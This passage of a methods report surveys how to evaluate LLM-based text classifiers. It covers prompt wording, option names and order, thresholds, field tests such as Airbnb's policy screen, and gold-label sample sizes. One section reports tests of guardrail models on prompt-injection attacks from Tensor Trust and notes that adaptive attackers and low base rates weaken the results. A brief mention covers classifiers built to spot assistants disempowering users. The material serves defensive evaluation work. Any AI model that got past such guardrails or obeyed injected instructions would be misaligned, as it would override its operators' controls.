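The choice of prompts probably matters more. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the allowed answers. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points between minimal prompts but only 2 to 3 points between complete ones. The results for text classification were less clear, and on one set of news stories the complete prompts did worse. All the models were small, with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Supposedly equivalent prompts can also differ in meaning. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found low consistency between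 rephrased prompts, but human raters scored the equivalence of the pairs at only 76 out of 100.

Changing a definition affects labels much more than rewording it. Mamaev and colleagues found that competing definitions changed 1.8 to 7 times as many labels as paraphrases did. One text describes about a dozen people outside a high school asking a school board member to resign. All three models labeled it a protest under a definition that requires three participants, but not under one that requires 50. The share of the 3,249 texts labeled as protests ranged from 5.5% to 72%, depending on the definition and the model. Asirvatham and colleagues also found that GPT follows a narrower definition. Its average "pro environment" rating for tweets about plants and landscapes fell from 50 to 5 when the definition covered only clean energy.

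Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested which texts are sensitive to the prompt. They switched six parts of a prompt on and off to make 64 versions, then ran them through seven open models on 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the studies where human coders agreed fairly well overall, two randomly chosen prompts gave GPT-OSS-20B different labels on 4% of the texts where all three coders agreed and 17% of the texts where they didn't. Five of the other six models showed the same pattern. Stating the classification rules helped most, raising agreement with the coders by about 3 points, similar to the gain from adding convention sentences in the re-runs.

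Users are therefore better off writing their rules in full than searching for the best phrasing. Running two phrasings on a few hundred texts is also cheap, and the rule is often unclear for the texts that get different labels. Even small changes can matter in research, so *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) used at least five wordings per task to test whether phrasing alters a study's conclusions.

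### Option names against definitions

Each option in a request to a decision model has a short name, such as "billing", and usually a definition. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, changed the names and the definitions separately to test whether the definition decides the answer.

They used two kinds of task. The ordinary tasks consisted of 833 items on the sentiment of film reviews and on whether one text implies another, where the category name almost reveals the answer. The other was PolicyBench, a set of artificial support tickets that the model must either escalate or hold, based on a rule that appears only in the definition, such as "the customer is on the Enterprise plan and asks for money back". The table shows accuracy for two small open decision models: Von, which was also in the re-runs, and one from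 the LAYA family.

| Options in the request | Ordinary tasks: LAYA | Ordinary tasks: Von | PolicyBench: LAYA | PolicyBench: Von |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual names, with definitions | 84.9% | 85.1% | 74.2% | 85.2% |
| Letters as names, with definitions | 79.7% | 85.1% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Swapped names, with correct definitions | 13.6% | 85.1% | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| Usual names, no definitions | 85.6% | 51.0% | 56.9% | 50.0% |

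On the ordinary tasks, LAYA did as well without definitions as with them, and when a name contradicted its definition, LAYA mostly followed the name. It could use the definitions, since it reached 79.7% with definitions alone. On PolicyBench, replacing "escalate" and "hold" with A and B raised LAYA's accuracy by 15 points.

The cause was a single expression in the code. LAYA's software puts the name before the definition in the model's input, while Von's software includes only the definition. Without retraining either model, Azizi and colleagues removed the names from LAYA's input and added them to Von's. LAYA's accuracy no longer depended on the names, while Von's accuracy on the ordinary tasks with swapped names fell from 85% to 23%.

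General language models can have the same weakness. On PolicyBench, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 78.9% to 90.9% when the answers were A and B, and Mistral-7B gained 15 points. Both are small, older models. The larger ones that Mamaev and colleagues tested followed changes in definitions well, perhaps partly because their answers were "include" and "exclude", which give as little information about the concept as A and B do.

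Azizi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which renaming the options changed Jev's answers a lot, but they did not test Jev themselves. Deliberately swapped names are also rare in practice. A name that is slightly too narrow, like "Incitement to Violence" in the re-runs, is a more realistic problem.

A user can check for this effect without any gold labels by asking the same question twice with different option names and the same definitions. If the probabilities change, the names influence the answer. The best response depends on the task:

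- If the rule is only in the definitions, letters are the better names. Telling LAYA to ignore the names was worth only 1.4 points, compared with 15 for replacing them.
- If the names are informative, replacing them can do harm. It cost LAYA 5 points on the ordinary tasks.
- If the names have to stay, the user can run both versions and send disagreements to staff. LAYA's two versions agreed on 81% of the PolicyBench tickets, and its accuracy on those was 89%.

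A confidence threshold is a poor substitute because, with swapped names on the ordinary tasks, LAYA's wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones.

In the same experiments, adding "Is it false that" to a yes-or-no question barely changed the probability of "yes", although it should have reversed the answer. LAYA's accuracy therefore fell from 64% to 36%, and Von's from 74% to 26%. Positively phrased questions are more reliable for these models.

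### Order of the options

The company's three teams have no natural order, so their order in a request is often just the order in which a programmer typed them. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Jev on 1,700 exam questions, with each question's options in eight different orders. The newer version, Jev 1.14, was about 50% accurate, and its accuracy varied by only 1.5 points between orders.

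Many individual answers changed despite this stability. When Song and colleagues reversed the original order, 113 right answers (13%) became wrong, 120 wrong answers became right, and 176 changed from one wrong option to another. Over all eight orders, 28% of the originally right answers were wrong at least once, compared with 9% when the researchers sent the original request eight times.

Decision models have no general advantage over chat models when answer options are reordered. In a test on 487 questions that the decision model Jev 1.14 and six chat models all got right at first, Jev later got 16% wrong in at least one option order, compared with under 2% for GPT-6.1-sol and 30% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

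These questions are harder than most classification tasks, and difficulty matters a lot. With ten options, Jev lost 16% to 20% of its right answers on easy questions and at least half on hard ones. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) included two ordinary classification tasks with 20 options each. The table shows the share of answers that changed after a single shuffle, with a set of exam questions for comparison.

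| Model | Messages to a bank | Newsgroup posts | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 3.0% | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Mercury Decide | 3.7% | 5.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.9% | 6.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 7.7% | 14.3% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% | 18.7% | 44.4% |

Option order is a minor problem for Jev users whose categories are fairly clear, but it grows with the number of options. On the bank messages, shuffling the options changed 4.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers when there were two options and 17% when there were 20.

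Huang and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B about each option separately, so that order could not affect the answers. Shuffling the options changed more than a third of the model's ordinary answers when these separate answers did not clearly favor one option, and 7% when they did. The ordinary answers had an average confidence above 90% in both cases, so confidence did little to identify the answers that a shuffle would change.

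One remedy is to rotate the list until every option has been in every position, then average the probabilities. Huang and colleagues propose another, called Runoff, which scores each option on its own, keeps the top few, and then compares only those in every rotation. Across five datasets, shuffling the options changed an average of 5.3% of Jev's answers without either remedy, 2.2% with full rotation and 0.9% with Runoff. The changes that remain with Runoff occur because Jev sometimes answers identical requests differently. The remedies mainly improve consistency, as either one raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, from 80.6% to 81.5%.

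Most users can keep the options in a fixed order. Otherwise, a software update that re-sorts the list could change some labels, which could be mistaken for a change in the tickets. Users can check whether rotation is worth the extra cost by shuffling the options once on a few hundred of their own texts.

### What the model has already learned about a category

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested how far instructions can change the meaning a language model already has for words like "toxic". They gave nine models up to 1,000 texts from each of five datasets of toxic or hateful language, taken from social media, gaming, news comments and a forum. The models labelled the texts first when given only the category's name, and then when given definitions or examples.

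Using each dataset's own definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across the different prompts, 34.8% of the original errors disappeared. Prompting corrected about half of the errors the model had made with moderate confidence (60% to 70%), but only 21% of those made with confidence above 90%.

Several things make these figures hard to interpret. The counts behind the 34.8% suggest that it also covers prompts with deliberately wrong definitions, so good instructions alone may do better. In a separate test on irony and subjectivity, adding examples corrected 45% of the errors. Some of the confident "errors" may come from wrong gold labels, which no accurate instruction can fix. The researchers did not control how confident the models were, so the link between confidence and uncorrected errors is only a correlation.

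Casanova and colleagues tested the effect of wrong definitions in a controlled experiment, applying one dataset's definitions to another dataset and changing nothing else. Narrow definitions of hate speech made the models flag too few texts, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and a broad definition of toxicity in gaming made them flag too many, by 13 points. The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%. High confidence is therefore no evidence that the definition fits the task.

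The definition also affected accuracy more than the model did. For the comments on Fox News articles, accuracy ranged from 62% to 78% depending on the definition, whereas switching models typically changed it by about 5 points. One borrowed definition did slightly better on average than the datasets' own (82.6%), perhaps because the labellers had not followed their written definitions closely.

Before choosing a model, a user can ask each candidate to explain the category in its own words and compare the answers with the codebook. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. The correlation is strong enough to help shortlist models but too weak to replace a test on labelled texts.

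### Errors that differ by category

What a model has learned can also make it reluctant to use certain labels, or too ready to use them. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, calls this social-desirability bias, a tendency to give the answer that seems more acceptable. The audit covers three older models with 7 billion parameters, on six tasks with tweets and under four prompts. With the neutral prompt, the models' errors on two of the tasks went in opposite directions:

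| Model | Offensive tweets missed | False alarms for "offensive" | Hateful tweets missed | False alarms for "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Zephyr's result for hate speech shows that a total can mislead. It labelled 43.0% of the tweets as hateful, which matched the true share because its misses and false alarms cancelled out. If 10% of the tweets had been hateful and its error rates had stayed the same, it would have reported about 28%.

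All three models understated opposition to abortion. According to the gold labels, 67.5% of the tweets about abortion were against it, but Zephyr classified 27.9% as against, and Mistral and Qwen2.5 each classified 43.9% that way.

The name "social-desirability bias" implies a cause that the audit can't establish, because the three models differ in base model and training data as well as in alignment. The labellers may, for instance, have followed an unstated convention of inferring opposition from indirect hints, which could produce the same shortfall. The practical finding is better supported: a model's errors can be very uneven across categories, and another model's may be uneven in the opposite direction.

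None of the prompts fixed this for all the models. Adding language about safety and avoiding harm lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 37.1%. Letting it reason before answering raised the estimate to 53.9%, but slightly increased the share of hateful tweets it missed. Anyone who uses a classifier to count things should therefore measure misses and false alarms separately for each category, and again after changing the model or prompt. Separate thresholds for each category can also help, as they did for Jev on the unfair terms of service.

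## Evidence from classifiers in use

A few organisations have published measurements of a classifier's accuracy on their own traffic, with their own rules and at the prevalence they face, which controlled experiments don't show. Their tests also include costs and time limits that benchmarks leave out, though outsiders can seldom check the tests.

### A live policy check at Airbnb

Airbnb uses a classifier to screen content, before it goes online, for violations of its pricing and payment transparency policy. The classifier handles thousands of requests a minute and must return a score within 200 milliseconds. A false alarm blocks legitimate content, so precision matters a lot. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha compared models for this job on 10,000 weighted examples held out of training.

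With an instruction of about 400 words, GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 82% and a recall of 96%, for an F1 of 0.88. For every 1,000 violations, it would catch 960 and wrongly block about 210 legitimate items. It returns a verdict without a probability, so Airbnb can't raise a threshold to get fewer false alarms and would have to rewrite the instruction. It is also far too slow, with a median response time of about 900 milliseconds.

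Airbnb's own classifier started as Gemma4-E2B, a small open model with 2 billion effective parameters. Its F1 rose from 0.563 to 0.902 after further training on hundreds of thousands of examples from Airbnb. Its median response time is 35 milliseconds. Because it returns a score, Airbnb can choose a threshold that favours precision.

Jev was the most accurate untrained model that answered within 100 milliseconds, but well behind the fine-tuned one. Gibson and Elmalaha also tried a 2,700-word instruction with worked examples and common false positives. It raised the F1 of the large proprietary chat models by one to three points, about as much as stating the rules did in the experiments on political science texts. The models fast enough for Airbnb also improved only modestly.

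As in the re-runs, the comparison may favour the fine-tuned classifier a little if its training and test labels came from the same process. Gibson and Elmalaha also report F1 for each model that returns a score at the threshold that worked best on the test examples, while a real user has to choose a threshold beforehand. Models that return only a verdict have no threshold to adjust, so their results did not benefit from this. But other measures ranked the models almost identically, so this is unlikely to change the conclusion.

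Whether a smaller company should copy Airbnb depends mostly on volume. At thousands of requests a minute, the leading proprietary models cost about a hundred times as much as one rented graphics processor running the small model. Below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, or about 20,000 to 40,000 a day, the proprietary models are cheaper. Most companies receive far fewer tickets than that, and few companies have hundreds of thousands of labelled tickets.

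### What weighting does

Evaluators usually weight examples when a test set has a different mix from live traffic. If 1% of posts break a policy, a random sample of 10,000 posts would contain only about 100 violations, which is too few to measure recall precisely. A team might instead collect 5,000 violations and 5,000 legitimate posts.

On a test set of 5,000 violations and 5,000 legitimate posts, a classifier that catches 96% of violations and flags 2% of legitimate posts would raise 4,800 correct flags and 100 false alarms, for a precision of 98%. But in live traffic, legitimate posts are 99 times as common as violations. To estimate precision there, each legitimate example should count 99 times as much, which turns the 100 false alarms into 9,900 and lowers precision to 33%, while recall stays at 96%.

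If Airbnb's weights work this way, the 82% is an estimate for real traffic, which a balanced benchmark can't provide. The weights have to be right, though, which requires a good estimate of how common violations are.

### Chats that researchers may not read

AI companies also use classifiers to describe how people use their products. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reported that the non-work share of ChatGPT use had grown from 53% to more than 70%. The researchers did not read the messages. For a later dataset that uses the same classifiers, software removes personal details, GPT-5-mini labels each message using up to ten earlier messages as context, and the researchers work with the labels (OpenAI, *Download data and methodology*).

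This protects users, but it also means the researchers can't produce gold labels for the chats they describe. OpenAI instead compared the classifiers' answers with human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users had agreed to share them. Those chats took place on a third-party chatbot, so they may differ from chats on ChatGPT. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post about the paper, this check used only 149 conversations. A sample of that size would include about six examples of a category that makes up 4% of chats.

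Donated chats are a better substitute. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their full ChatGPT histories, 202,590 conversations in all. They ran two of the companies' classifiers on them, using GPT-5-mini:

- OpenAI's intent classifier decides whether a user is asking for information, wants the chatbot to do something, or is expressing something.
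- The purpose classifier comes from the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude. It sorts chats into work, coursework and personal use.

One of the two researchers then labelled 194 of the conversations without seeing the classifiers' answers.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) covers a third kind of question, whether the chatbot completed the user's task. Two researchers labelled 300 WildChat conversations for task completion, also without seeing the model's labels. The table shows agreement in all three studies.

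| Question about the chat | Texts | Who was compared | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, coursework or personal | 194 donated chats | Classifier and one person | 0.82 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 194 donated chats | Classifier and one person | 0.55 |
| Topic | 149 WildChat chats | People with each other | 0.46 |
| Whether the task was completed | 300 WildChat chats | Two people | 0.25 |
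| Quality of the interaction | 149 WildChat chats | People with each other | 0.13 |

The purpose classifier did well, especially on coursework, where its F1 was about 0.95. Its most common mistake was to label personal chats as work, which happened in 15 of the 194 cases. People agreed on the quality of an interaction barely more often than chance would produce, so comparing a classifier's output with their quality labels cannot show whether it is accurate.

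The low agreement on intent comes mainly from the "expressing" category. The classifier found 78% of the chats the researcher put in this category, but only 35% of the chats it put there belonged. In many of the misclassified chats, the user described a personal problem and then asked for help with it. The classifier put roughly a fifth of recent conversations under "expressing". If the same error rates apply to them, the true share is about 0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78, or 9%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the raw share as an upper bound.

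That correction doesn't apply to OpenAI's published figures, because the definitions differ. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella defined "expressing" as sharing emotions, statements or reflections. OpenAI uses the term for messages that neither ask for information nor request a task, so even a very personal message about a health worry is not "expressing" if it asks what to do.

Disagreement about whether tasks were completed had a simpler cause. Many of the disputed chats contained no task, such as one where the user typed "Hi" and the chatbot asked how it could help. One researcher labeled these as completed and the other as not completed. A sentence in the codebook on how to label chats without a task would have settled the disagreement.

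That study also shows how much weighting can matter. The researchers drew equal numbers of chats from each of the classifier's three labels (completed, partially completed and not completed), because uncompleted tasks are relatively rare. They agreed with each other on 62% of the sample. After weighting the sample to match the full dataset, they estimated that they would agree with the classifier on 72% and 81% of all chats. The 62% is unweighted, so these figures don't show that the classifier agrees with people more often than they agree with each other.

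### Synthetic chats and borrowed checks

Anthropic has the same privacy problem. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that summarises each conversation with Claude, groups similar summaries and names each group, so that analysts see only the groups. Besides privacy, the paper points out that reviewers might have to read distressing material and could never read millions of messages a day.

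Clio's developers tested it on 19,476 synthetic transcripts generated from a known list of categories. Clio assigned 94% to the right high-level category, compared with 5% for guessing. This shows that the grouping works and that the summaries lose little information. But a transcript written to fit one category is probably easier to classify than a real chat, where a user may start with a tax question and end up asking for a birthday poem. Clio's accuracy on real conversations is therefore likely to be lower than 94%.

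Public chats are real, but they may cover different subjects from the chats a classifier sees in use. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for image generators, while the largest category on Claude.ai was web and mobile app development.

The measure of agreement can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses classifiers to find chats in which an assistant may be disempowering its users, and rates several factors as none, mild, moderate or severe. On 350 ratings from 50 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 was within one level of a human labeller 96% of the time. But a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every item except those the labeller rated severe. Actual cases of disempowerment are rarer, and the researchers could do only a more limited check on them.

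Later studies sometimes rely on these checks instead of doing their own. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reuses OpenAI's instructions and categories without a new manual check, because earlier work had validated them. Its chats come from WildChat, as did those in the earlier check. But that check was small and people agreed only moderately on topics, so it is weak support for the study's findings about topics.

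*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) did this more carefully. The researchers refined their classifier's instruction on one set of labelled chats and tested it on another, which two reviewers had labelled without seeing the classifier's answers. The classifier's kappa with the reviewers' consensus was 0.74, and agreement was nearly the same on both sets, so the refinement had not just fitted the instruction to quirks of the first set.

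### Moderation of real chats

Moderation shows more clearly what happens when a tool is used on a new kind of text. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages that people had sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023. About 7% were toxic. The researchers ran existing detectors, most of them built for social media posts, on these messages. They also trained copies of RoBERTa on various older datasets and on half of the Vicuna messages, then tested the copies on the other half.

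| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 84.3% | 11.7% | 0.21 |
| Perspective API | 90.9% | 2.7% | 0.05 |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 0.12 |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 0.35 |
| RoBERTa trained on online comments (Jigsaw) | 57.1% | 19.0% | 0.28 |
| RoBERTa trained on abuse of chatbots (ConvAbuse) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 0.52 |
| RoBERTa trained on the Vicuna messages | 75.9% | 68.7% | 0.72 |

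OpenAI's tool and Perspective were usually right when they flagged a message, but they missed nearly all of the toxic ones. HateBERT caught most of the toxic messages, but its flags were no more likely to be correct than a random choice of messages. People often insult others openly on social media, but the toxic messages to Vicuna were often requests, such as a polite instruction to write something hateful. Among the models trained on other data, the one trained on ConvAbuse, the older dataset most similar to the Vicuna messages, had the best F1.

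These are old trained detectors, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current language model would do. The results are more useful for showing how much the choice of threshold matters. Perspective's recall was 2.7% at its recommended threshold of 0.7. When Lin and colleagues tried a threshold of about 0.04 in a trial, it missed only 1 of 48 toxic messages. They used this setting to discard about 60% of the messages in the first stage of collection, then labelled the rest themselves. Perspective was quite good at selecting messages for people to read, though almost useless as an automatic filter.

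Decision models can have the same problem as guardrails, which are classifiers that check messages to or from an AI system. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested decision models on prompt injection, where a message tries to make a model ignore its instructions. The test used 150 attacks and 150 harmless queries from the public benchmark Tensor Trust. At the default threshold of 0.5, the smallest Tev1 model caught 11% of the attacks, while a small LAYA model caught 61% and flagged 1.3% of the harmless queries.

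Larger decision models did much better. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless queries, Clef, the smaller Clef Flash and a larger version of Tev1 caught 96% to 99% of the attacks, while two others caught about 80%. Gemma4-8B, which reasoned in writing before it answered, caught 87%. Written reasoning also creates a practical risk, because answers can get cut off. In one set-up, the software treated cut-off answers as "harmless", and the detection rate fell to 55%.

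These good results are still weak evidence of accuracy in live use. One per cent of 150 harmless queries is one or two queries, so the thresholds depend on very few examples. Half of the test messages were attacks, while a live system might receive one attack per thousand messages. At that rate, a guardrail that catches 98% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages has a precision of about 9%. Real attackers can also adapt to the guardrail, which a fixed benchmark doesn't test.

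A company that can't read its users' messages can't easily find out how well its guardrail performs. *CorrectGuard* (2026) proposes training a second model to predict whether each of the guardrail's decisions is right, using the message or a transformed version of it. In tests with three trained guardrails, the benefit was smaller when the guardrail was already accurate. The company would still need examples with known right answers to train the second model.

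### A newsletter's story queue

A small organisation can test a classifier on its own records in a few hours. Zinner (2026), in *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, did this at *Future Shock*, a newsletter whose staff can review only some of each day's stories. The comparison covered five decision models on several tasks. For the story queue, Zinner took 220 past stories, 79 of which the newsletter had marked as important, and counted how many of the 79 each ranking placed in the top half.

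A random order would put about 40 of the important stories in the top half. Jev put 49 there, Perplexity's decision model put 56, and two scores the newsletter already stored put 57 and 64. In a follow-up with 169 stories, the newsletter's current scoring rules put 50 of the 59 important stories in the top half, and a newer version of Jev put 39 there. Zinner kept the existing rules.

This was a sensible decision, but the test doesn't show that Jev is worse at recognising important news. The labels came from the newsletter's own earlier decisions, which were partly automated. If the stored scores or similar rules influenced those decisions, the scores would match the labels partly for that reason. The score that found 64 may also have used information the models did not have. For a fair comparison, an editor would need to judge a sample of stories again without seeing any scores.

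Labels of this kind are common because they cost nothing. The company with the ticket queue could, for example, use the team that closed each old ticket as the gold label. But if staff handled misrouted tickets themselves instead of passing them on, a classifier that chose the right team would be marked wrong. Old decisions can reveal a classifier that fails badly, but they are poor evidence for choosing between two that score within a few points of each other.

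Zinner found a similar problem with the default threshold when Clef Flash judged whether incomplete information was enough to answer a question. It scored all 120 answerable cases below 0.5, so the default threshold would have rejected every one. Yet it was the best of the models at ranking the answerable cases above the others.

### What published field tests leave out

Even tests on an organisation's own texts often exclude texts that are hard to classify. *Zero-shot prompt-based classification* (Münker, Kugler and Rettinger, 2025) uses German tweets about the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023 instead of a benchmark. Two experts reviewed about 7,000 tweets and found that only around 3,000 fitted any of the five topics. On tweets that had a topic, a fine-tuned BERT model reached an F1 of about 0.86, and the best zero-shot model from 2023 was comparable.

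The zero-shot instructions listed the five topics but didn't include a "none of these" option. Since 57% of the unfiltered tweets fit none of the topics, a classifier with those options could label at most 43% of them correctly. Adding a "none" option is the obvious fix, and in Zinner's tests four decision models always chose it when the correct answer was missing. But those questions were simple, and Jev did worse than a trained method on a harder version of this task in the re-runs.

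Companies also keep much of what they learn private. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes how a platform estimates the share of its content that breaks each policy, using weighted samples and labels from a language model. The paper reports results mainly in relative terms because the absolute levels are confidential, so outsiders can't work out a classifier's precision.

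The published results are also selective. Airbnb's engineers wrote about a classifier that worked, built with the company's own framework, and a team whose classifier failed has much less reason to write about it. The average of the few available scores therefore probably overstates how well both zero-shot and fine-tuned classifiers perform. Comparing several models on the same traffic is more informative, because selective publication affects the gaps between models less than it affects their scores. Airbnb's result is good evidence that training helped a small model a great deal on that policy, but weak evidence of the accuracy another company would get.

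## Labelled samples from the user's own data

A company can measure a classifier's accuracy on its own tickets by having staff label a few hundred of them and comparing the labels with the classifier's answers. If two people each label the same 300 tickets at a minute per ticket, each spends about five hours.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The company first has to decide which texts the score should cover. Normally these are all the texts the classifier will receive in use, such as all tickets from the past three months, including those in other languages and those that belong to none of the three teams. Leaving out difficult texts, as the study of German tweets about the energy crisis did, raises the score without improving the classifier.

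A program should then draw tickets at random from the whole set. The latest 300 tickets are a poor substitute, because half of them might be about the same outage, and 150 reports of one outage carry much less information than 150 unrelated tickets.

Two people should label every ticket separately, using the codebook and without seeing the classifier's answers. *MetaPersona* (2026), which used a language model to pick out empirical papers, had two annotators label 100 papers with the model's own instruction as their guideline. The annotators' agreement with each other measured how well defined the task was, and the model's agreement with their final labels measured the model's performance. With only one labeller, it is hard to tell whether the classifier is bad or the category is vague. After recording their agreement, the labellers can discuss the tickets they labelled differently, settle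 on a gold label for each and add the missing rule to the codebook.

Some researchers show labellers the model's answer. For *Not What, But How* (2026), two annotators checked 150 samples per model in a spreadsheet that listed the model's label next to a menu of "correct" and "incorrect". This is faster, but people tend to accept a plausible answer they would not have chosen themselves, so the measured accuracy is probably too high.

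It also helps to decide beforehand what score is good enough. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend basing that target on what the labels are for and how well people agree. In their example, four annotators with PhD-level expertise rated how specific students' study goals were. The annotators' agreement was above 0.85, so Fang et al. expected about the same from a model.

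### Separate tickets for the prompt and the score

Anyone who improves an instruction by reading the classifier's mistakes on a set of tickets will fit the instruction partly to those tickets. The final score therefore has to come from tickets that were not used to write the instruction.

Just choosing between prompts has the same effect. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 85%, and the company tests each on 100 tickets. The standard error of each score is 3.6 points. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 90% on average, by luck. Prompts for the same model share many errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but the best score still overstates that prompt's accuracy on average.

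*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), which used a language model to extract details from research papers, is a good example of splitting a labelled sample. The researchers refined their prompts on 26 papers and tested the final versions on 125 others. They reported results only for questions on which the model was more than 75% accurate. But with a test sample of 125 papers, the model's true accuracy on a question that just passed this cut-off could be 67%.

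A company with 300 labelled tickets might use 100 for writing the prompt and 200 for the score.

### How many labels

For a score near p, a 95% interval with a margin of E on either side needs about this many labels:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

For an expected accuracy of p = 0.90 and a margin of error of E = 0.05, the number of labels needed is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 140. Halving the margin quadruples that number, and narrowing it to 2 points takes about 860 labels.

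| Accuracy | Labels for ± 5 points | ± 3 points | ± 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70 | 200 | 460 |
| 90% | 140 | 380 | 860 |
| 80% | 250 | 680 | 1,540 |

The number of labels needed hardly depends on the size of the queue. About 140 are enough for 10,000 tickets or 10 million, as long as the tickets are chosen at random.

These numbers are for accuracy. Recall depends only on the tickets that truly belong to the category, and there may be few of them. If the sample contains 20 urgent tickets and the classifier found 16, its measured recall is 80%. The simple formula gives an interval from 62% to 98%, but it is unreliable for such small counts. Wilson's formula is better, where n is the number of true cases and z is 1.96:

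(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 16 out of 20, this gives (0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192, or 58% to 92%. The classifier might therefore miss as few as one urgent ticket in twelve or as many as two in five.

When there are many categories, a sample may also contain few examples of each. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) used a language model to sort about 204,000 social media posts into 12 topics and a boundary category, and checked it against 200 posts that people had coded. If those 200 posts were spread evenly over the 13 categories, each would have about 15. If the model found 12 of the 15 posts in a category, the 95% confidence interval would run from 55% to 93%. A sample of this size can therefore support a claim about overall accuracy, but not much of a claim about any single topic.

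### Rare categories

If 1% of tickets are urgent, a random sample of 200 contains two urgent ones on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. The company would have to label about 2,000 tickets to find 20 urgent ones.

Stratified sampling finds more of them with fewer labels. The company first runs the classifier on the whole queue and sorts the tickets into bands by their probability of being urgent. It then draws a random sample from each band, taking a larger share of the bands where urgent tickets are likely. For a queue of 10,000 tickets, the result might look like this:

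| Probability of "urgent" | Tickets in queue | Labelled | Urgent in sample | Weight | Estimated urgent in queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more (flagged) | 575 | 200 | 28 | 2.9 | 80.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1,025 | 200 | 3 | 5.1 | 15.4 |
| Below 0.1 | 8,400 | 200 | 0 | 42 | 0 |

The 600 labelled tickets include 31 urgent ones, compared with about six in a random sample of the same size. The company then weights the results to match the queue. Each ticket's weight is the number of tickets in its band divided by the number labelled in that band.

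| | Raw sample | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy | 71% | 95% |
| Precision | 14% | 14% |
| Recall | 90% | 84% |

Precision stays the same because all the flagged tickets come from one band. The 200 flagged tickets are enough to estimate it fairly well, at between 10% and 19%.

Recall is much less certain because the sample contained no urgent tickets in one band. When none of n sampled items has a property, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), here 1.5%. In a band of 8,400 tickets, that would mean 126 urgent ones, which would lower recall from 84% to 36%. Ruling out more than ten missed tickets in that band would take about 2,500 labels. A keyword search or a second classifier can help find the part of the band where misses are most likely. Even so, a precise recall figure for a rare category requires many labels,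 and anyone who reports one from a few hundred should give its confidence interval.

*Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether models can spot flaws inserted into descriptions of machine-learning experiments. Its human reviewers concentrated on items that the strongest models had got wrong, so the unweighted share they found valid is a low estimate for the full set. Among items that at least two of the three top models had solved, they found 82 of 88 valid. Fang and colleagues advise balancing the gold-labelled texts across categories, which also makes weighting necessary.

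### Choosing a threshold

Threshold tuning needs no new calls to the model, only the probabilities it has already returned and the gold labels. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) gives a simple example of why the default threshold of 0.50 can fail. If a model gives every true case a probability of 0.40 and every other case 0.10, a threshold of 0.30 classifies every case correctly, but the default misses every true case.

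One comparison tested six decision models on 100 logs of conversations and actions from an apartment-leasing agent. The task was to find the logs with a failure, such as a booking that did not go through. The target for an automatic alert was at least 80% for both precision and recall. Perplexity's model, OpenAI's Decisions API and Liquid's d1-ultra could reach this at some threshold. Tuning for the best F1 helped Clef Flash and the smaller Liquid d1 more, but they still fell short.

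A threshold chosen and scored on the same labels will look too good, for the same reason as a prompt. Husain and Saha recommend five-fold cross-validation, which avoids this without setting labels aside:

1. Divide the labelled items into five equal parts, each with the same share of true cases.
2. Using four of the parts, find the threshold with the best F1 among those that meet both minimums.
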